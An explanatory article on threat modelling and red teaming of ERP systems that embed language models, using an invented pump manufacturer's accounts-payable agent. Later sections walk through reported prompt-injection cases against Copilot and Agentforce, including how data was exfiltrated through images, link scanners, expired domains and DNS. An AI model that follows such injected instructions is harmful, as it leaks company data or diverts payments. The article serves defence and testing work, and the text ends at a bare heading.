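# Threat Modelling and Red Teaming of ERP Integrations That Embed Large Language Models

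## ERP systems, language models and the two security practices

An enterprise resource planning (ERP) system is software that a company uses to record and run its finance, purchasing, stock, payroll and related processes. Many ERP systems now contain large language models (AI programs that read and write text) or connect to models that run elsewhere. The models answer questions about the accounts, read invoices and, in some products, carry out transactions. An integration is a language model together with the prompts, tools, identities and connections that join it to an ERP system. Threat modelling means working out in advance how someone could use an integration to harm the company that runs it. Red teaming means trying out such attacks with the company's permission.

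Much of what an ERP system stores is routine data, such as price lists, stock counts, tax codes and employees' bank details. The security of these records matters because other processes use them automatically. A payroll run multiplies the recorded hours by the recorded pay rates and sends the resulting amounts to the bank accounts on file. A payment run pays suppliers in much the same way. Each run also adds entries to the general ledger, the central record of debits and credits from which accountants prepare the published accounts. An error in a stored record can therefore lead to a wrong wage, a payment to the wrong party or a misstated profit without anyone making a second mistake.

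### One purchase, from order to payment

Calder Pumps, an invented manufacturer, needs 40 electric motors. A production manager enters a request, and an employee in purchasing picks a supplier and creates a purchase order at €250 per motor, a total of €10,000. The order produces no accounting entry. According to *Exploring the Procure-to-Pay Process*, a training page from SAP, one of the largest ERP vendors, the first entry comes with the goods receipt, which a warehouse clerk posts when the motors arrive. The system compares the quantity with the order, debits €10,000 to stock and credits the same amount to a clearing account.

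When the invoice arrives, a clerk in accounts payable, the department that pays suppliers, enters it with a reference to the order, and the system compares the price. The second entry debits the clearing account and credits the supplier, so Calder now owes €10,000 and the clearing account is back at zero. A balance left in that account is a warning that goods have arrived without an invoice, or an invoice without goods. Finally, the accounting department runs the payment program, which SAP's *Describing the Source to Pay Business Process* explains is done at regular intervals. The program pays the invoice unless it is blocked.

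Accountants call the comparison of order, receipt and invoice three-way matching, and it can allow small differences. Microsoft's *Three-way matching policies* gives a worked example for the company's Dynamics 365 ERP system, in which a buyer orders five machines at 8,000 each and the supplier charges 8,100 each. The invoice passes because the system allows a unit price up to 8% above the order. In another case, two lines of the invoice fail on quantity because a warehouse worker was interrupted before posting the receipt. An invoice that fails matching is still processed unless the company has made approval of discrepancies compulsory.

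Matching checks quantities and prices, but not which bank account receives the money. The account number comes from the supplier record, which is the data the company stores about a supplier. If somebody replaces the account number in that record the day before the payment run, the €10,000 goes to a stranger, even though the motors and the invoice are genuine and the price is correct.

Companies guard against this mainly by limiting who can do what. An ERP administrator assigns each user one or more roles, which are bundles of permissions. A warehouse clerk, for example, can post receipts but cannot open payroll. Companies also apply segregation of duties, the rule that no one person may perform all the steps needed to commit a fraud, such as changing a bank account and approving a payment to it. In Dynamics 365, an administrator writes such a rule by naming two duties that the same user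 should not hold. Microsoft gives the example of acknowledging a delivery and paying the vendor for it, and warns that the system does not check compliance when the administrator creates the rule, so existing users may already break it. Microsoft's *Set up and apply segregation of duties* links the practice to requirements such as those of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on corporate financial reporting.

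### What a language model changes

The matching rule in an ERP system is ordinary code. It returns the same result every time for the same order, receipt and invoice, so a tester who has seen it reject an invoice with a price 9% too high knows it will reject the same invoice again. A language model, by contrast, builds its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the same input can produce different outputs from one run to the next. One harmless response is therefore weak evidence that the next will be harmless. Microsoft's guidance on threat modelling for AI, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, concludes that designers have to reason about a range of likely behaviour, including rare and severe outcomes.

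A second difference matters more for security. Older software can keep instructions apart from data. When a web shop looks up a customer's name in its database, the programmer can pass the name as a parameter, and the database engine will not execute it as a command, whatever the customer typed. A language model has no equivalent. It receives the developer's instructions and the text of the invoice in one stream, and predicts the next token from all of it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued against colleagues who expected the database remedy to carry over, on the grounds that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. Developers can train a model to give priority to their instructions, or mark the outside text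 as data, but David C thinks such measures make attacks less likely to succeed and may never remove the problem.

Prompt injection exploits this with text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text into the model's own input, such as a chat window, and indirect when the text arrives in content the model reads as part of its task. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. One applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model follows that instruction instead of assessing it as part of the document.

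ERP systems are particularly exposed to indirect injection because companies use them to process documents from outsiders, such as suppliers' invoices, customers' orders and applicants' CVs. An attacker needs only an address that outsiders can write to, not an account or password.

### From reading to acting

A language model on its own only produces text. To act in an ERP system, it needs tools, which are functions it can call to do things such as read an invoice or change a supplier record. The model writes a request for a tool, and the surrounding software runs the function and returns the result to the model as text. An agent is a language model that chooses and carries out several such steps towards a goal.

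The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard through which agents discover and call tools offered by other systems. It largely replaces the earlier practice of wiring each tool to each model separately. A server, such as one attached to an ERP system, publishes a list of tools with descriptions. The application that contains the model connects to the server, and the model reads the descriptions. An attacker can hide instructions for the model in a tool's description or output, which is known as tool poisoning. The MCP specification tells developers to treat descriptions of tool behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), an announcement by Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, reports that MCP's developer kits had passed 400 million downloads a month in July 2026, four times as many as at the start of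 the year.

The harm a misled model can do depends on its tools. Query assistants are at the cautious end. In *Chatting with your ERP*, Ruiz Gómez, Andrés Susinos and colleagues (2025) describe one they built for a defence manufacturer. An employee asks a question in plain language, one model turns it into a database query, runs it and repairs any errors, and a second model criticises the query and a sample of the results. They tried several freely available models on eleven questions. The best answered ten correctly, and three answered none. Their first step is to open the database in read-only mode so that the assistant cannot change any records. It could still give a wrong answer or disclose data to someone who should not see it, and either can be serious.

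Some products also prepare transactions for a person to approve. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes an agent in Business Central, another Microsoft ERP product, that watches a mailbox for PDF invoices, extracts the figures, identifies the supplier and drafts a purchase invoice, but never posts it without human approval. SAP's *Automate journal entry preparation for manual accruals* describes an agent that likewise lists journal entries for review and confirmation. Its entries are for accruals, which are costs that belong to a period although the invoice has not yet arrived. Such designs depend heavily on how carefully the reviewer checks the drafts.

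Full action means that the agent can change the records itself. The tools that Microsoft documents for the Dynamics 365 MCP server let an agent create, update and delete records, open forms, fill in fields and press the buttons on them, within the security role of the user under whose identity it runs. Vendors covered the distance from chat assistant to this in about three years:

- **September 2023.** SAP launched Joule, its generative AI assistant, whose later growth Dotson (2026), in *SAP expands Joule into an agentic work layer*, traces.
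- **2025.** Microsoft opened Dynamics 365 to agents with a fixed set of 13 tools. In November it previewed a replacement that reaches hundreds of thousands of functions, and Microsoft's *Evolving the Dynamics 365 ERP Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server* names triggering journal entries among the uses. In October Oracle, another large ERP vendor, had presented an agent that matches invoices to orders and receipts and routes them for approval and payment.
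- **March and April 2026.** Microsoft put the number of ERP actions available to agents at 650,000, a figure that Smith (2026), in *MCP Enablement Brings AI Automation to Dynamics 365 at Vast Scale*, reports. Oracle (2026) announced applications that can "make and execute decisions within business processes", and two weeks later extended them to finance and supply chains.
- **May to October 2026.** SAP introduced what it calls the Autonomous Enterprise in May and, as Dotson reports, made it generally available in October. Agents from other vendors can connect through SAP's gateway, as its chief technology officer told Tredger (2026), in *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule*.

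Nearly all of this evidence comes from vendors' statements about their own products, and some announcements describe features the software does not yet have. ERP Today's *SAP’s Autonomous Finance Push Turns CFO Attention to Governance* lists error resolution and intercompany reconciliation among the aims of an SAP closing assistant due in the second quarter of 2026, but SAPinsider reports that AI-assisted error resolution and intercompany matching will arrive only in early 2027. Vendors do sell products that can post transactions unattended, though customers may not let them do so. Product names are a poor guide to how much of this capability a company is buying. Oracle and Microsoft both sell a "Payables Agent", but Microsoft's stops at a draft, while Oracle's *Payables Agent for Invoice Ingestion, Compliance, and Control* advertises "near-touchless processing" from invoice capture until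 the invoice is ready for payment.

David C's rule for judging such designs is to assume that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, then ask what the worst result would be. The worst result is a leak if the assistant is read-only, but if an agent can edit supplier records, it is the loss of Calder's €10,000 and every other payment due that week.

### Threat modelling, penetration testing and red teaming

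A threat model is a structured account of what is protected, from whom, how it can be attacked and what defences exist. Microsoft advises starting with the assets and asking early what the system must never do. The team then identifies the trust boundaries, which are the points where data or requests pass between parties or components that are trusted to different degrees, such as the mailbox that receives suppliers' invoices. Threat modelling doesn't require a working system, so a team can do it while the design is still easy to change, but the model includes only what the team thought of.

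A penetration test is an authorised search for exploitable technical flaws within a defined set of systems. Red teaming is an authorised exercise in which testers pursue an attacker's goal against a system. They may achieve it without finding a technical flaw, for instance by sending a persuasive email to a hurried approver. Calder could use all three practices and would learn something different from each.

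| Practice | Question it answers | Possible finding at Calder (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | What could go wrong, and what would stop it? | Text in a supplier's invoice could lead to a change of bank account, and no control covers that route |
| Penetration test | Which flaws in these systems can an attacker exploit? | The supplier portal shows one supplier's invoices to another |
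| Red teaming | Can an attacker reach this goal? | Testers diverted a test payment in 3 of 20 attempts |

The last finding is an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that reach a stated goal under stated conditions. Red teams need this rate because the model's output varies, so an attack could fail 17 times in a row and succeed on the eighteenth attempt.

If AI specialists test only the model and ERP specialists test only the ERP system, both can miss an attack that depends on the connection between the two. Calder's accounts-payable agent is an example. It reads emailed invoices and has a tool for updating supplier records, because suppliers sometimes change banks. The AI specialists put instructions into sample invoices and find that the model sometimes follows them. They rate the problem as minor because, with no tools attached, the model only produces a few odd sentences.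 The ERP specialists find that a warehouse clerk's login cannot change a bank account but the agent's can, which is correct because an administrator gave the agent that permission. When the model and the ERP system are connected, an invoice from outside can cause the model to request a change to a supplier's bank account. The ERP system saves the new number because the agent's role permits the change, and it has no way to check whether anyone at Calder asked for it.

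Microsoft's guidance describes the same pattern in general terms. Microsoft reports that many teams see more failures at handovers between components than at the boundaries everyone thinks to guard, because nothing enforces the designers' intentions at the handovers. It gives no count of cases, so this is practitioners' experience rather than a measurement, but the mechanism at Calder is plausible without statistics. Testing components separately can also overstate risk. An easily fooled model may do little damage if its only tool writes drafts and a careful person reads them.

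Vendors test their agents with hostile documents. Microsoft's safety tests of its Payables Agent included malicious invoice content, though the agent's FAQ doesn't give the results. Even good results would apply only partly to customers' deployments, because each customer adds its own mailbox, permissions and approval rules, which introduce further security gaps.

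## Mapping the integration: data flows, identities and trust boundaries

A customer can find such gaps only by mapping its own deployment, because a vendor's diagram leaves out the customer's mailbox, roles and approval rules. The map shows components joined by arrows, each representing data or a request passing from one to another. The rest of the threat model depends on this map, because a team is unlikely to think of attacks on a route it has not drawn.

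### Drawing the map

A good way to start is to follow one business event from beginning to end. At Calder this could be a supplier's invoice, from the email's arrival to the bank's payment. In most integrations, the route begins with an input, such as an email, a document or a typed question. Orchestration software combines the input with prompts, the developers' standing instructions, and sends the whole text to the model host, the computers that run the model, which often belong to another company. Retrieval adds material from the ERP system or a document store. When the model requests a tool, the orchestration software calls it, and the ERP system's authorisation check compares the request with the roles of the account that made it. The outputs are answers, drafts and finished transactions. Human approvers see some of them, and logs record what the components did.

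Every tool needs an arrow in each direction, because its reply is added to the text the model reads. SAP's *Model Context Protocol Adapter*, the documentation for a component that opens custom applications to agents, warns that data returned by the application can manipulate an agent into unintended actions. At Calder, a supplier could type a sentence into an address field on the supplier portal, and the agent might read it weeks later in a reply from Calder's own ERP system.

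For each arrow, the team records who controls the content, whose identity the request carries and whether the company can undo the step.

The sender of a message often does not control its content. When the model sends the ERP system a request to change a bank account, the request comes from Calder's software, but an outsider may have supplied the account number and even prompted the change. A safe rule is to keep the outsider's name on each successive arrow until content from an independent source replaces what the outsider supplied. A purchase order that Calder's staff wrote before the invoice arrived is independent, but a summary that the model wrote from the invoice is not.

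Identities need more care because one request can involve two people or programs. An agent with a delegated identity acts with some or all of the permissions of the user it serves. Otherwise, it may have its own account or use a technical account that several programs share. Oracle points out that a powerful technical account can leave an audit trail that shows what happened but not whether the requester was authorized to do it. The map should name both the requester and the account that the ERP system checks.

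Even delegation can be implemented badly. Programs usually prove their identity with a token, which states who the holder is and what the holder may do. In its guidance on MCP servers run by customers or other companies, SAP tells operators never to forward a user's token unchanged, because the server and any agent behind it would then have all of that user's permissions, and the log would not show which agent had acted. The server should exchange the token for a new one that identifies the agent, records the user and allows only what the particular tool needs.

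Whether a step can be reversed often depends on time. A clerk can delete a draft, and an accountant can cancel a posted invoice with a reversing entry. Calder can restore a changed account number in a minute if someone notices before the next payment run. After the bank executes the payment, recovery depends on other people. Reading a record changes nothing in the ERP system, but if the data goes to another company, Calder can't take it back.

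A trust boundary lies wherever one of these answers changes, for instance where outside text enters a prompt or where a request starts to carry the agent's permissions. The team writes down what enforces each boundary. An authorisation check is code and refuses the same request every time. A line in the prompt telling the model never to change bank details is less reliable, given the weakness that David C describes. Oracle suggests keeping instructions and outside content in separate parts of the prompt and fixing an order of precedence, with policy above tool output and tool output above the user's request. Separation probably helps, but the order looks doubtful for an agent like Calder's, whose tool output includes text that suppliers wrote.

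Oracle also recommends writing a "job contract" for each agent that lists the intended outcomes, the prohibited ones, the permitted tools and data, and the points that require human review. It sorts agents into four classes by the harm they could do. Answering questions about leave policy is low risk, recommending something without updating the system is medium, and creating or changing transactions is high. Payments, payroll and supplier banking are critical. Giving an agent a new tool can change its class, so the team should redraw the map before deploying the tool.

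### Three ways of connecting a model

Who built the connection determines how much of the map a customer can fill in from its own knowledge. The ERP vendor may supply the whole assistant, the customer may build an agent on a vendor's platform, or an outside agent may connect to the ERP system.

SAP's Joule and the agents in Oracle's Fusion applications belong to their vendors. SAP's *Integration, Security, Ethics & Governance* describes a target architecture in which all agent traffic passes through a single gateway. The gateway limits which systems an agent can reach and sends critical decisions to a person. It also controls tool use down to individual parameters, so a company could in principle let an agent change a supplier's telephone number but not its bank account. Each agent has its own identity, and users can grant it a limited subset of their permissions for unattended work. Agents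 from other companies must also authenticate through SAP's identity services.

SAP presents this as a direction of development and concedes that governance and compliance "are not yet fully solved across industries". Its developer documentation still marked the gateway as not generally available in August 2026. Tredger reports that the general release in October included "agentic orchestration and integration capabilities". A customer planning to rely on the gateway's parameter rules should ask SAP to demonstrate that they work.

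Oracle makes fewer promises about Fusion. Its guidance lists controls that a customer may already have, such as security roles, approval routing and audit records, and advises linking each of the agent's capabilities to them. If the customer adds custom tools, whoever builds them is responsible for preserving the user's identity on the way to the ERP system. Oracle calls this "not an assumed platform guarantee". With either vendor, the map will contain components that the customer can't inspect. Each is best recorded as an assumption, with the vendor document that supports it.

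Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents with little programming, lets the customer see more. Its agents can reach Dynamics 365 through Microsoft's ERP MCP server. Each of the 13 tools on the original server had a specific business function, so a reviewer could read the list and know what an agent might do. The replacement has about twenty general tools, which can reach "millions" of actions, according to Microsoft's documentation. A reviewer can therefore learn little from the tool list about what an agent can do, and has to look at the agent's security role instead.

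The server gives an agent with a purchasing role only the menu items, fields and data types that the role covers, and Microsoft states that the system rejects explicit calls to anything else. Agents also have no access to the forms that administrators use to manage users, assign roles and configure segregation of duties. Microsoft mentions only forms when describing this restriction, so customers should check that the server's data tools and custom actions, which are separate routes, don't give agents access to the same settings.

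By default, the server accepts connections from Copilot Studio and the code editor Visual Studio Code, and an administrator must approve any other client. A connection into the ERP system can therefore start on a developer's laptop. The server doesn't handle attachments, so a PDF invoice has to reach the agent by another route, such as a mailbox connection. The roles in Dynamics 365 don't govern what comes in that way.

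An outside agent runs on software that the ERP vendor neither built nor hosts. NetSuite, Oracle's ERP product, admits such agents through its AI Connector, which uses MCP. Oracle's *Associated Risks, Controls, and Mitigation Strategies* explains that access is off by default. An administrator must grant MCP permission to a role and install the tools, and each user must then consent to each agent. The tools run with that user's permissions, never with an administrator role or one that has full permissions. They can't start scripts with elevated privileges or send web requests to outside destinations, and NetSuite logs every use.

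The ban on outbound requests stops a tool inside NetSuite from sending data elsewhere, but the tool's normal job is to return data to an agent that is already outside. If the user has also connected the agent to email or a shared drive, the data can leave through those connections. Oracle advises care with such combinations and recommends agents that ask the user before taking sensitive actions. This confirmation takes place in the outside agent's software, not in NetSuite. Oracle describes prompt injection as "out of NetSuite control", and its examples of what a misled agent might do include making payments and granting approvals.

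| Connection | What the vendor controls | What the customer has to decide or secure |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's assistant (SAP Joule, Oracle Fusion agents) | Standard agents and tools, the identity service, the authorisation check | Roles, approval rules, the outside documents that agents read, identity in custom tools |
| Agent built on a platform (Copilot Studio with Dynamics 365) | The MCP server, filtering by role, excluded administration forms, the default list of clients | Prompts, the agent's role, mailbox and other connections, custom actions, extra clients |
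| Outside agent (NetSuite AI Connector) | Access off by default, no administrator roles, limits on tools, logging of tool use | The choice of agent and model host, the agent's other connections, the tools to install, confirmation by users |

All three vendors check permissions in code at the edge of the ERP system. They differ mostly in how much of the integration they cannot see. Customers who use an outside agent have the most choice, but they also have the most to secure.

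### SAP's rules for outside agents

SAP customers also have to check whether they may connect an outside agent. In April, SAP (2026) published a policy on the use of its APIs, the interfaces through which one program calls another. Customers and other companies may use SAP's published APIs for their documented purposes. Section 2.2.2 prohibits connecting them to generative or partly autonomous AI systems that "plan, select, or execute sequences of API calls", except through architectures, data services or pathways that SAP endorses. The clause covers an agent that decides for itself which calls to make, but not a conventional program that posts invoices in a fixed order. SAP may throttle, suspend or end access if customers break the rules, and it forbids workarounds such as proxies, custom code and impersonation.

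SAP gives system load and security as its main reasons. In slides for customers, SAP (2026) says automated AI traffic is growing several times faster than human activity, with spikes that the older interfaces were not built to handle. ASUG, the Americas' SAP user group, reports on a June webinar in its *SAP API Policy Overview* (2026). The report quotes SAP architect Christof Momm, who attributes the heavy traffic to agents that know little about the system and tend to work by trial and error, which multiplies their calls. He said SAP had to throttle some customers to keep them from slowing the service for others.

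The security argument concerns the software between the agent and the ERP system. In a sponsored article, SAP warned that many MCP servers keep long-lived credentials, and that one compromised software package can spread to a great many installations. The week SAP published the policy, attackers compromised hundreds of packages, including some from SAP's ecosystem. That is a good reason to keep unvetted servers away from a payment system. SAP also makes the more commercial argument that an agent that reads enough SAP data learns how SAP represents a business, from the sales order to the ledger. SAP distinguishes access to a customer's transactions from extraction of this structure.

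Customers objected within days. In its statement *New SAP API Policy* (2026), DSAG, the German-speaking SAP user group, accepted the security concerns as legitimate but argued that the restrictions appeared to go further than technically necessary. It complained that SAP had not made clear which APIs the policy affected or what standing the documents had in customers' contracts. It asked SAP not to change usage rights unilaterally or retroactively, and to announce any new charges well in advance. The concern about charges predates the policy. In 2017, a British judge ruled that the drinks company Diageo owed SAP more than £54 million because people using Salesforce, another vendor's sales system, had indirectly accessed SAP data (Techzine, 2026).

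Techzine itself objects to SAP's preferred route, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), in which an outside agent hands a task to Joule and Joule selects the operations to perform. SAP argues that Joule makes fewer mistakes because it has the business context. Techzine replies that passing every request through two models adds cost and delay and makes the result less predictable, and that SAP could have handled the load with stricter rate limits. Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) urged chief information officers to push back. The load argument seems a weak basis for a ban, because a rate limit works whatever kind of program is calling. A2A also adds a data flow to the threat model, because text written by the outside agent becomes an input to Joule.

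SAP has since softened its position in its architecture guidance. By July, ASUG was reporting that SAP had added an option for MCP servers from other companies, which Momm said customers would use at "their own risk". The guidance now permits these servers if the customer authenticates every connection, respects the rate limits, secures the server and complies with the whole API policy, "in particular the section on General API Controls". That section contains the ban on autonomous agents. The guidance and the policy are consistent only if the guidance counts as one of the endorsed architectures, and SAP's slides do list it among the reference architectures for agents. A customer whose payments depend on such a connection should get written confirmation from SAP that it is permitted, because a suspension could also stop invoices from going through.

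SAP does not endorse every route through its own software either. The adapter for custom applications mentioned earlier is an SAP product in beta, and SAP forbids using it as a gateway to the APIs of SAP's own applications. It has no protection against prompt injection, no automatic rate limits, no approval step and no specific log of what agents do. SAP tells developers to add those controls themselves, for example with the MCP Gateway in its Integration Suite, which gives each agent its own credentials and records which tools the agent uses.

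Some agents avoid APIs altogether. *Bitka za uporabniško izkušnjo se seli na področje umetne inteligence* (2026), a report in the Slovenian computer magazine Monitor, describes a demonstration in which a Salesforce agent entered suppliers in an SAP system by itself. Salesforce argued that this did not break the policy because the agent had used service accounts and the ordinary user interface. Experts disagreed about whether it was a plain breach of the policy's spirit or a grey area. A mapping team that examined only the API connections would miss an agent that creates suppliers by filling in screens. A service account would also make it hard to find out who had asked for the new supplier.

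### Calder's map

Calder Pumps and its figures are invented. The company has 900 suppliers and receives 12,000 invoices a year, or about 48 each working day. It built its accounts-payable agent on a platform and gave the agent its own ERP account. The agent reads invoice emails, looks up supplier records, drafts changes to them and proposes payments. One clerk confirms the changes and another approves the payments. The finance manager must also approve any payment above €25,000. The ERP system pays suppliers once a week, so an average payment run covers about 230 invoices.

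The table follows one invoice containing a request for Calder to use a new bank account. Each row represents an arrow, and the last column shows the trust boundary it crosses.

| Arrow | Who controls the content | Identity used | Can Calder undo it? | Trust boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Email with PDF invoice to mailbox | Anyone who can send an email | None that Calder has verified | Yes, by deleting the email | Outside world to Calder |
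| 2. Mailbox to orchestration software, which adds the text to the prompt | The sender, alongside Calder's own instructions | Agent's mailbox account | Yes | Outside text joins trusted instructions |
| 3. Prompt to model host | The sender and Calder | Calder's account with the model provider | No, the data has left | Calder to model provider |
| 4. Model's tool request to orchestration software | The model, influenced by the sender | None, because the model has no login | Yes, until the software runs the tool | Model's text becomes an action |
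| 5. Request to look up the supplier record | The model, influenced by the sender | Agent's ERP account | Nothing to undo | ERP authorisation check |
| 6. Supplier record back to the model | Calder's staff, and the supplier for fields it fills in | Agent's ERP account, then Calder's account with the model provider | No, the data has left | ERP system to model provider |
| 7. Request to draft a new account number | The sender, through the model | Agent's ERP account | Yes | ERP authorisation check |
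| 8. Draft to clerk, then to live supplier record | The sender, unless the clerk corrects it | Clerk's login | Yes, until the payment run | Draft to live record |
| 9. Request to propose a payment | The sender for the invoice figures, the supplier record for the account | Agent's ERP account | Yes | ERP authorisation check |
| 10. Proposal to one or two approvers | As in the row above, plus the agent's summary | Each approver's login | Yes, until the payment run | Proposal to approved payment |
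| 11. Payment file to bank | The ERP system, using the approved data | Calder's credentials at the bank | Only if the banks can recover the money | Calder to bank |
| 12. Records of each step to the logs | Calder's software, with any outside text that it copies | Each system's own account | No, by design | Working systems to audit record |

The row for the draft is incomplete, because Calder's tool for updating supplier records can save a change either as a draft or straight into the live record. The prompt tells the model always to choose the draft, but the ERP specialists checked the agent's account and found that its role permits both. If a hostile invoice causes the model to save the change directly, the request passes the authorisation check and the clerk never sees it. Calder's managers believed they had bought a system in which a person confirms every new bank account, but that confirmation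 depends on the model following its prompt. The team therefore adds a thirteenth arrow, from the tool request to the live supplier record, which crosses the authorisation check but no human approval.

Later approvals do not make up for this. At €10,000, the invoice for the motors is small enough to need only one approver, who repeats the three-way match by comparing the amount with the order and the receipt. Payment size alone determines whether a second approval is needed, even when the bank details have just changed.

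Even when the model saves a draft, the clerk who confirms it has little information to check it against. The screen shows the invoice, which the sender controls, and the agent's summary, which the sender has influenced. If the clerk wants to call the supplier, the most readily available telephone number is the one printed on the invoice. The map contains no account number from an independent source anywhere between the email and the bank.

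## How attackers reach the model and its platform

Email is the obvious way into Calder's agent, because anyone can write to the invoice mailbox. Outsiders can also reach a model through a web form, a conversation, a link, another agent or a tool's description. An attacker who exploits flaws in the software around the model may not need to mislead the model at all. Security researchers have documented attacks through all of these routes, most of them since 2025.

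Some of the researchers' findings are stronger evidence than others. In a laboratory demonstration, researchers attack an agent they built themselves, so success proves only that the attack works against that design. A flaw in a product that companies were already using is stronger evidence, even if the vendor patched it before anyone exploited it. Only a few of the cases below are attacks by criminals. Most of the researchers work for companies that sell protection against such attacks, so they have a reason to publicise their findings, but a vendor's patch is good confirmation that a flaw was real.

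Most of the cases also concern office software or customer relationship management (CRM) software, which stores a company's contacts and sales. The same attack routes usually work against an ERP system, because agents there read outsiders' text in the same way. The damage may differ, because an attacker could cause a payment to the wrong bank account rather than steal a list of sales leads.

### Email

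In June 2025 the security company Aim Labs published EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email and files. The attacker sends an employee an email that contains instructions for the model. When the employee later asks an ordinary question, Copilot retrieves the email along with genuine material, and the instructions cause it to pass internal data to the attacker. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, includes EchoLeak in its history of zero-click attacks, which succeed without the victim clicking anything.

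Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, but attackers could still use the same entry point, email, in late 2026. On 3 December, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presented three new attacks on Copilot found at Cato Networks, a network security company. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Allow Zero-Click Data Theft* (Tamilselvan, 2026) explains that each attack began with an email that the recipient did not need to open. Copilot retrieved the email while answering a legitimate request, treated its text as instructions and collected confidential information that the recipient was entitled to see. Microsoft's safeguards against injected instructions did not stop any of the three attacks.

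The attacks differed in how the data got out. In one, Copilot's answer referred to an image on an outside server. The browser could load images only from listed servers, but a trusted Microsoft service, which the list did not cover, made its own request to the outside server. The request carried text from an internal email, and the researchers found that text in their server's log.

Another attack used files that Copilot generated and saved to OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's file storage services. Between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, the researchers' server received requests from links in the files, although nobody had opened the files. The researchers thought the timing and form of the requests fitted an automatic link scanner, which would mean that a security feature had sent the data out. In the remaining attack, code running in Copilot's code environment sent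 data straight to an outside server, although Microsoft describes that environment as closed to network traffic in both directions.

Cato lists the image attack as patched on 15 November and the file attack on 11 November, and it knew of no customers who had been victims. An ERP assistant could leak data in similar ways. If the screen where Calder's clerk reads the agent's summaries loads images from the web, it could leak supplier data, although nobody at Calder would think of that screen as a way to send anything. An assistant that saves monthly purchasing reports to a shared drive could leak data through a link scanner.

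In these attacks on Copilot, the hostile email works only when an employee asks a question, but Calder's agent starts work as soon as an email arrives, so an attacker can choose the moment and try again at will. *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) describes Zenity's test of an agent with this design. Zenity used Copilot Studio to build a copy of a customer-service agent that Microsoft had showcased, which read incoming email, looked up the customer and replied. By emailing the agent, Zenity obtained the file that listed which employee looked after each customer, and then records from a connected Salesforce CRM system, without any employee having to act. Microsoft responded by blocking the prompts that Zenity had used.

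That was a laboratory demonstration, but its design is the closest to Calder's. Unlike the demonstrated system, Calder's agent does not answer emails, so an attacker gets neither data nor any hint about which wording worked. The attacker could still send many variants and wait to see whether a payment arrived.

### Forms and stored records

A web form lets an outsider write directly into a company's records. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead form, for example, takes the details of visitors to a company's website and adds them to its CRM system as leads, or possible customers. Staff may then ask an agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce platform to review those details. In the year to September 2026, three security companies published attacks that began with this form.

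Noma disclosed ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce Agentforce that The Hacker News (2025) reported in September 2025. The researchers put their instructions in the description field of a sales lead form, which accepted 42,000 characters, according to Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*. When an employee asked about the lead, the model read the field and followed the instructions. Salesforce restricted the web addresses that the agent's output could send data to, but one approved domain had expired. Whoever registered it next would receive whatever the agent sent there. Salesforce patched the flaw and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses.

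In the PipeLeak attack, which Capsule Security published in April 2026, the agent fetched CRM data with one of its ordinary functions and emailed it to an outsider, according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026). The attacker's instructions could make the agent query many leads beyond the attacker's own entry and send them in bulk.

Salesforce at first accepted that the injection worked but called the leak "configuration-specific", because customers could have required a person to confirm the agent's actions. Capsule replied that manual approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent, and blamed insecure defaults. Capsule seems right about the defaults, because many customers will not find and switch on an optional control. Claw Times, a small site relaying a report by VentureBeat, says Salesforce later fixed the specific scenario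 and made human confirmation the default when agents send email.

SalesBleed followed in September. Poireault (2026) reports in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that Zenity's researchers took company names and deal sizes, and could have asked for anything the agent's query tool could reach. They bypassed Salesforce's list of trusted addresses by using the Domain Name System (DNS), which computers use to look up a website's name before contacting it. The lookup reaches a server run by the name's owner, so an attacker who owns a domain can receive data hidden in the name even if the computer never loads a page. Zenity reported the problem in June, and Salesforce completed its fix on 18 August.

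Salesforce's repairs closed three routes for taking data out: the expired domain, the unconfirmed email and the DNS lookup. Agents still have to read what strangers type into the form, and the model may follow instructions it finds there. David C argues that prompt injection may never go away, so we would expect this pattern, in which attackers use the same input and find new ways to take data out. Customers should assume that each such patch stops one attack but leaves the method usable.

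Capsule published PipeLeak together with a similar case in Microsoft's software, which it named ShareLeak. The researchers typed instructions into an ordinary field of a SharePoint form, such as the comments box. A Copilot Studio agent processed the form and mistook the comment for a system command. It read customers' names, addresses and telephone numbers from connected lists and sent them out by email. Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the behaviour as suspicious, but the agent still sent the data. An alert that does not block the action helps the later investigation but does not prevent the loss.

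Claw Times says Capsule reported the flaw to Microsoft on 24 November 2025 and the patch came on 15 January 2026. It also says the patch did not fully prevent the leak. CSO Online does not report this and says customers need take no further action, so the claim may come from confusing the patch with the safety mechanism that failed. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) lists the flaw as critical, fixed and not exploited.

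Microsoft gave ShareLeak, a flaw in Copilot Studio, a number in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, where its official entry is MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). PipeLeak, a flaw in Agentforce that worked in almost the same way, reportedly did not qualify for a number. Many security teams watch the catalogue to learn what to fix, and a team that relied on it would have missed PipeLeak.

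ERP systems have many comparable fields, such as the address field on Calder's supplier portal. If the agent reads an attacker's text months later, the portal's logs may be gone, and the employee whose question led the agent to the text will look like the cause. In an integration with delegated identity, the attacker also gains the permissions of whoever asks the question, so the same text does more harm when a finance director asks than when a trainee does.

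### Conversations and links

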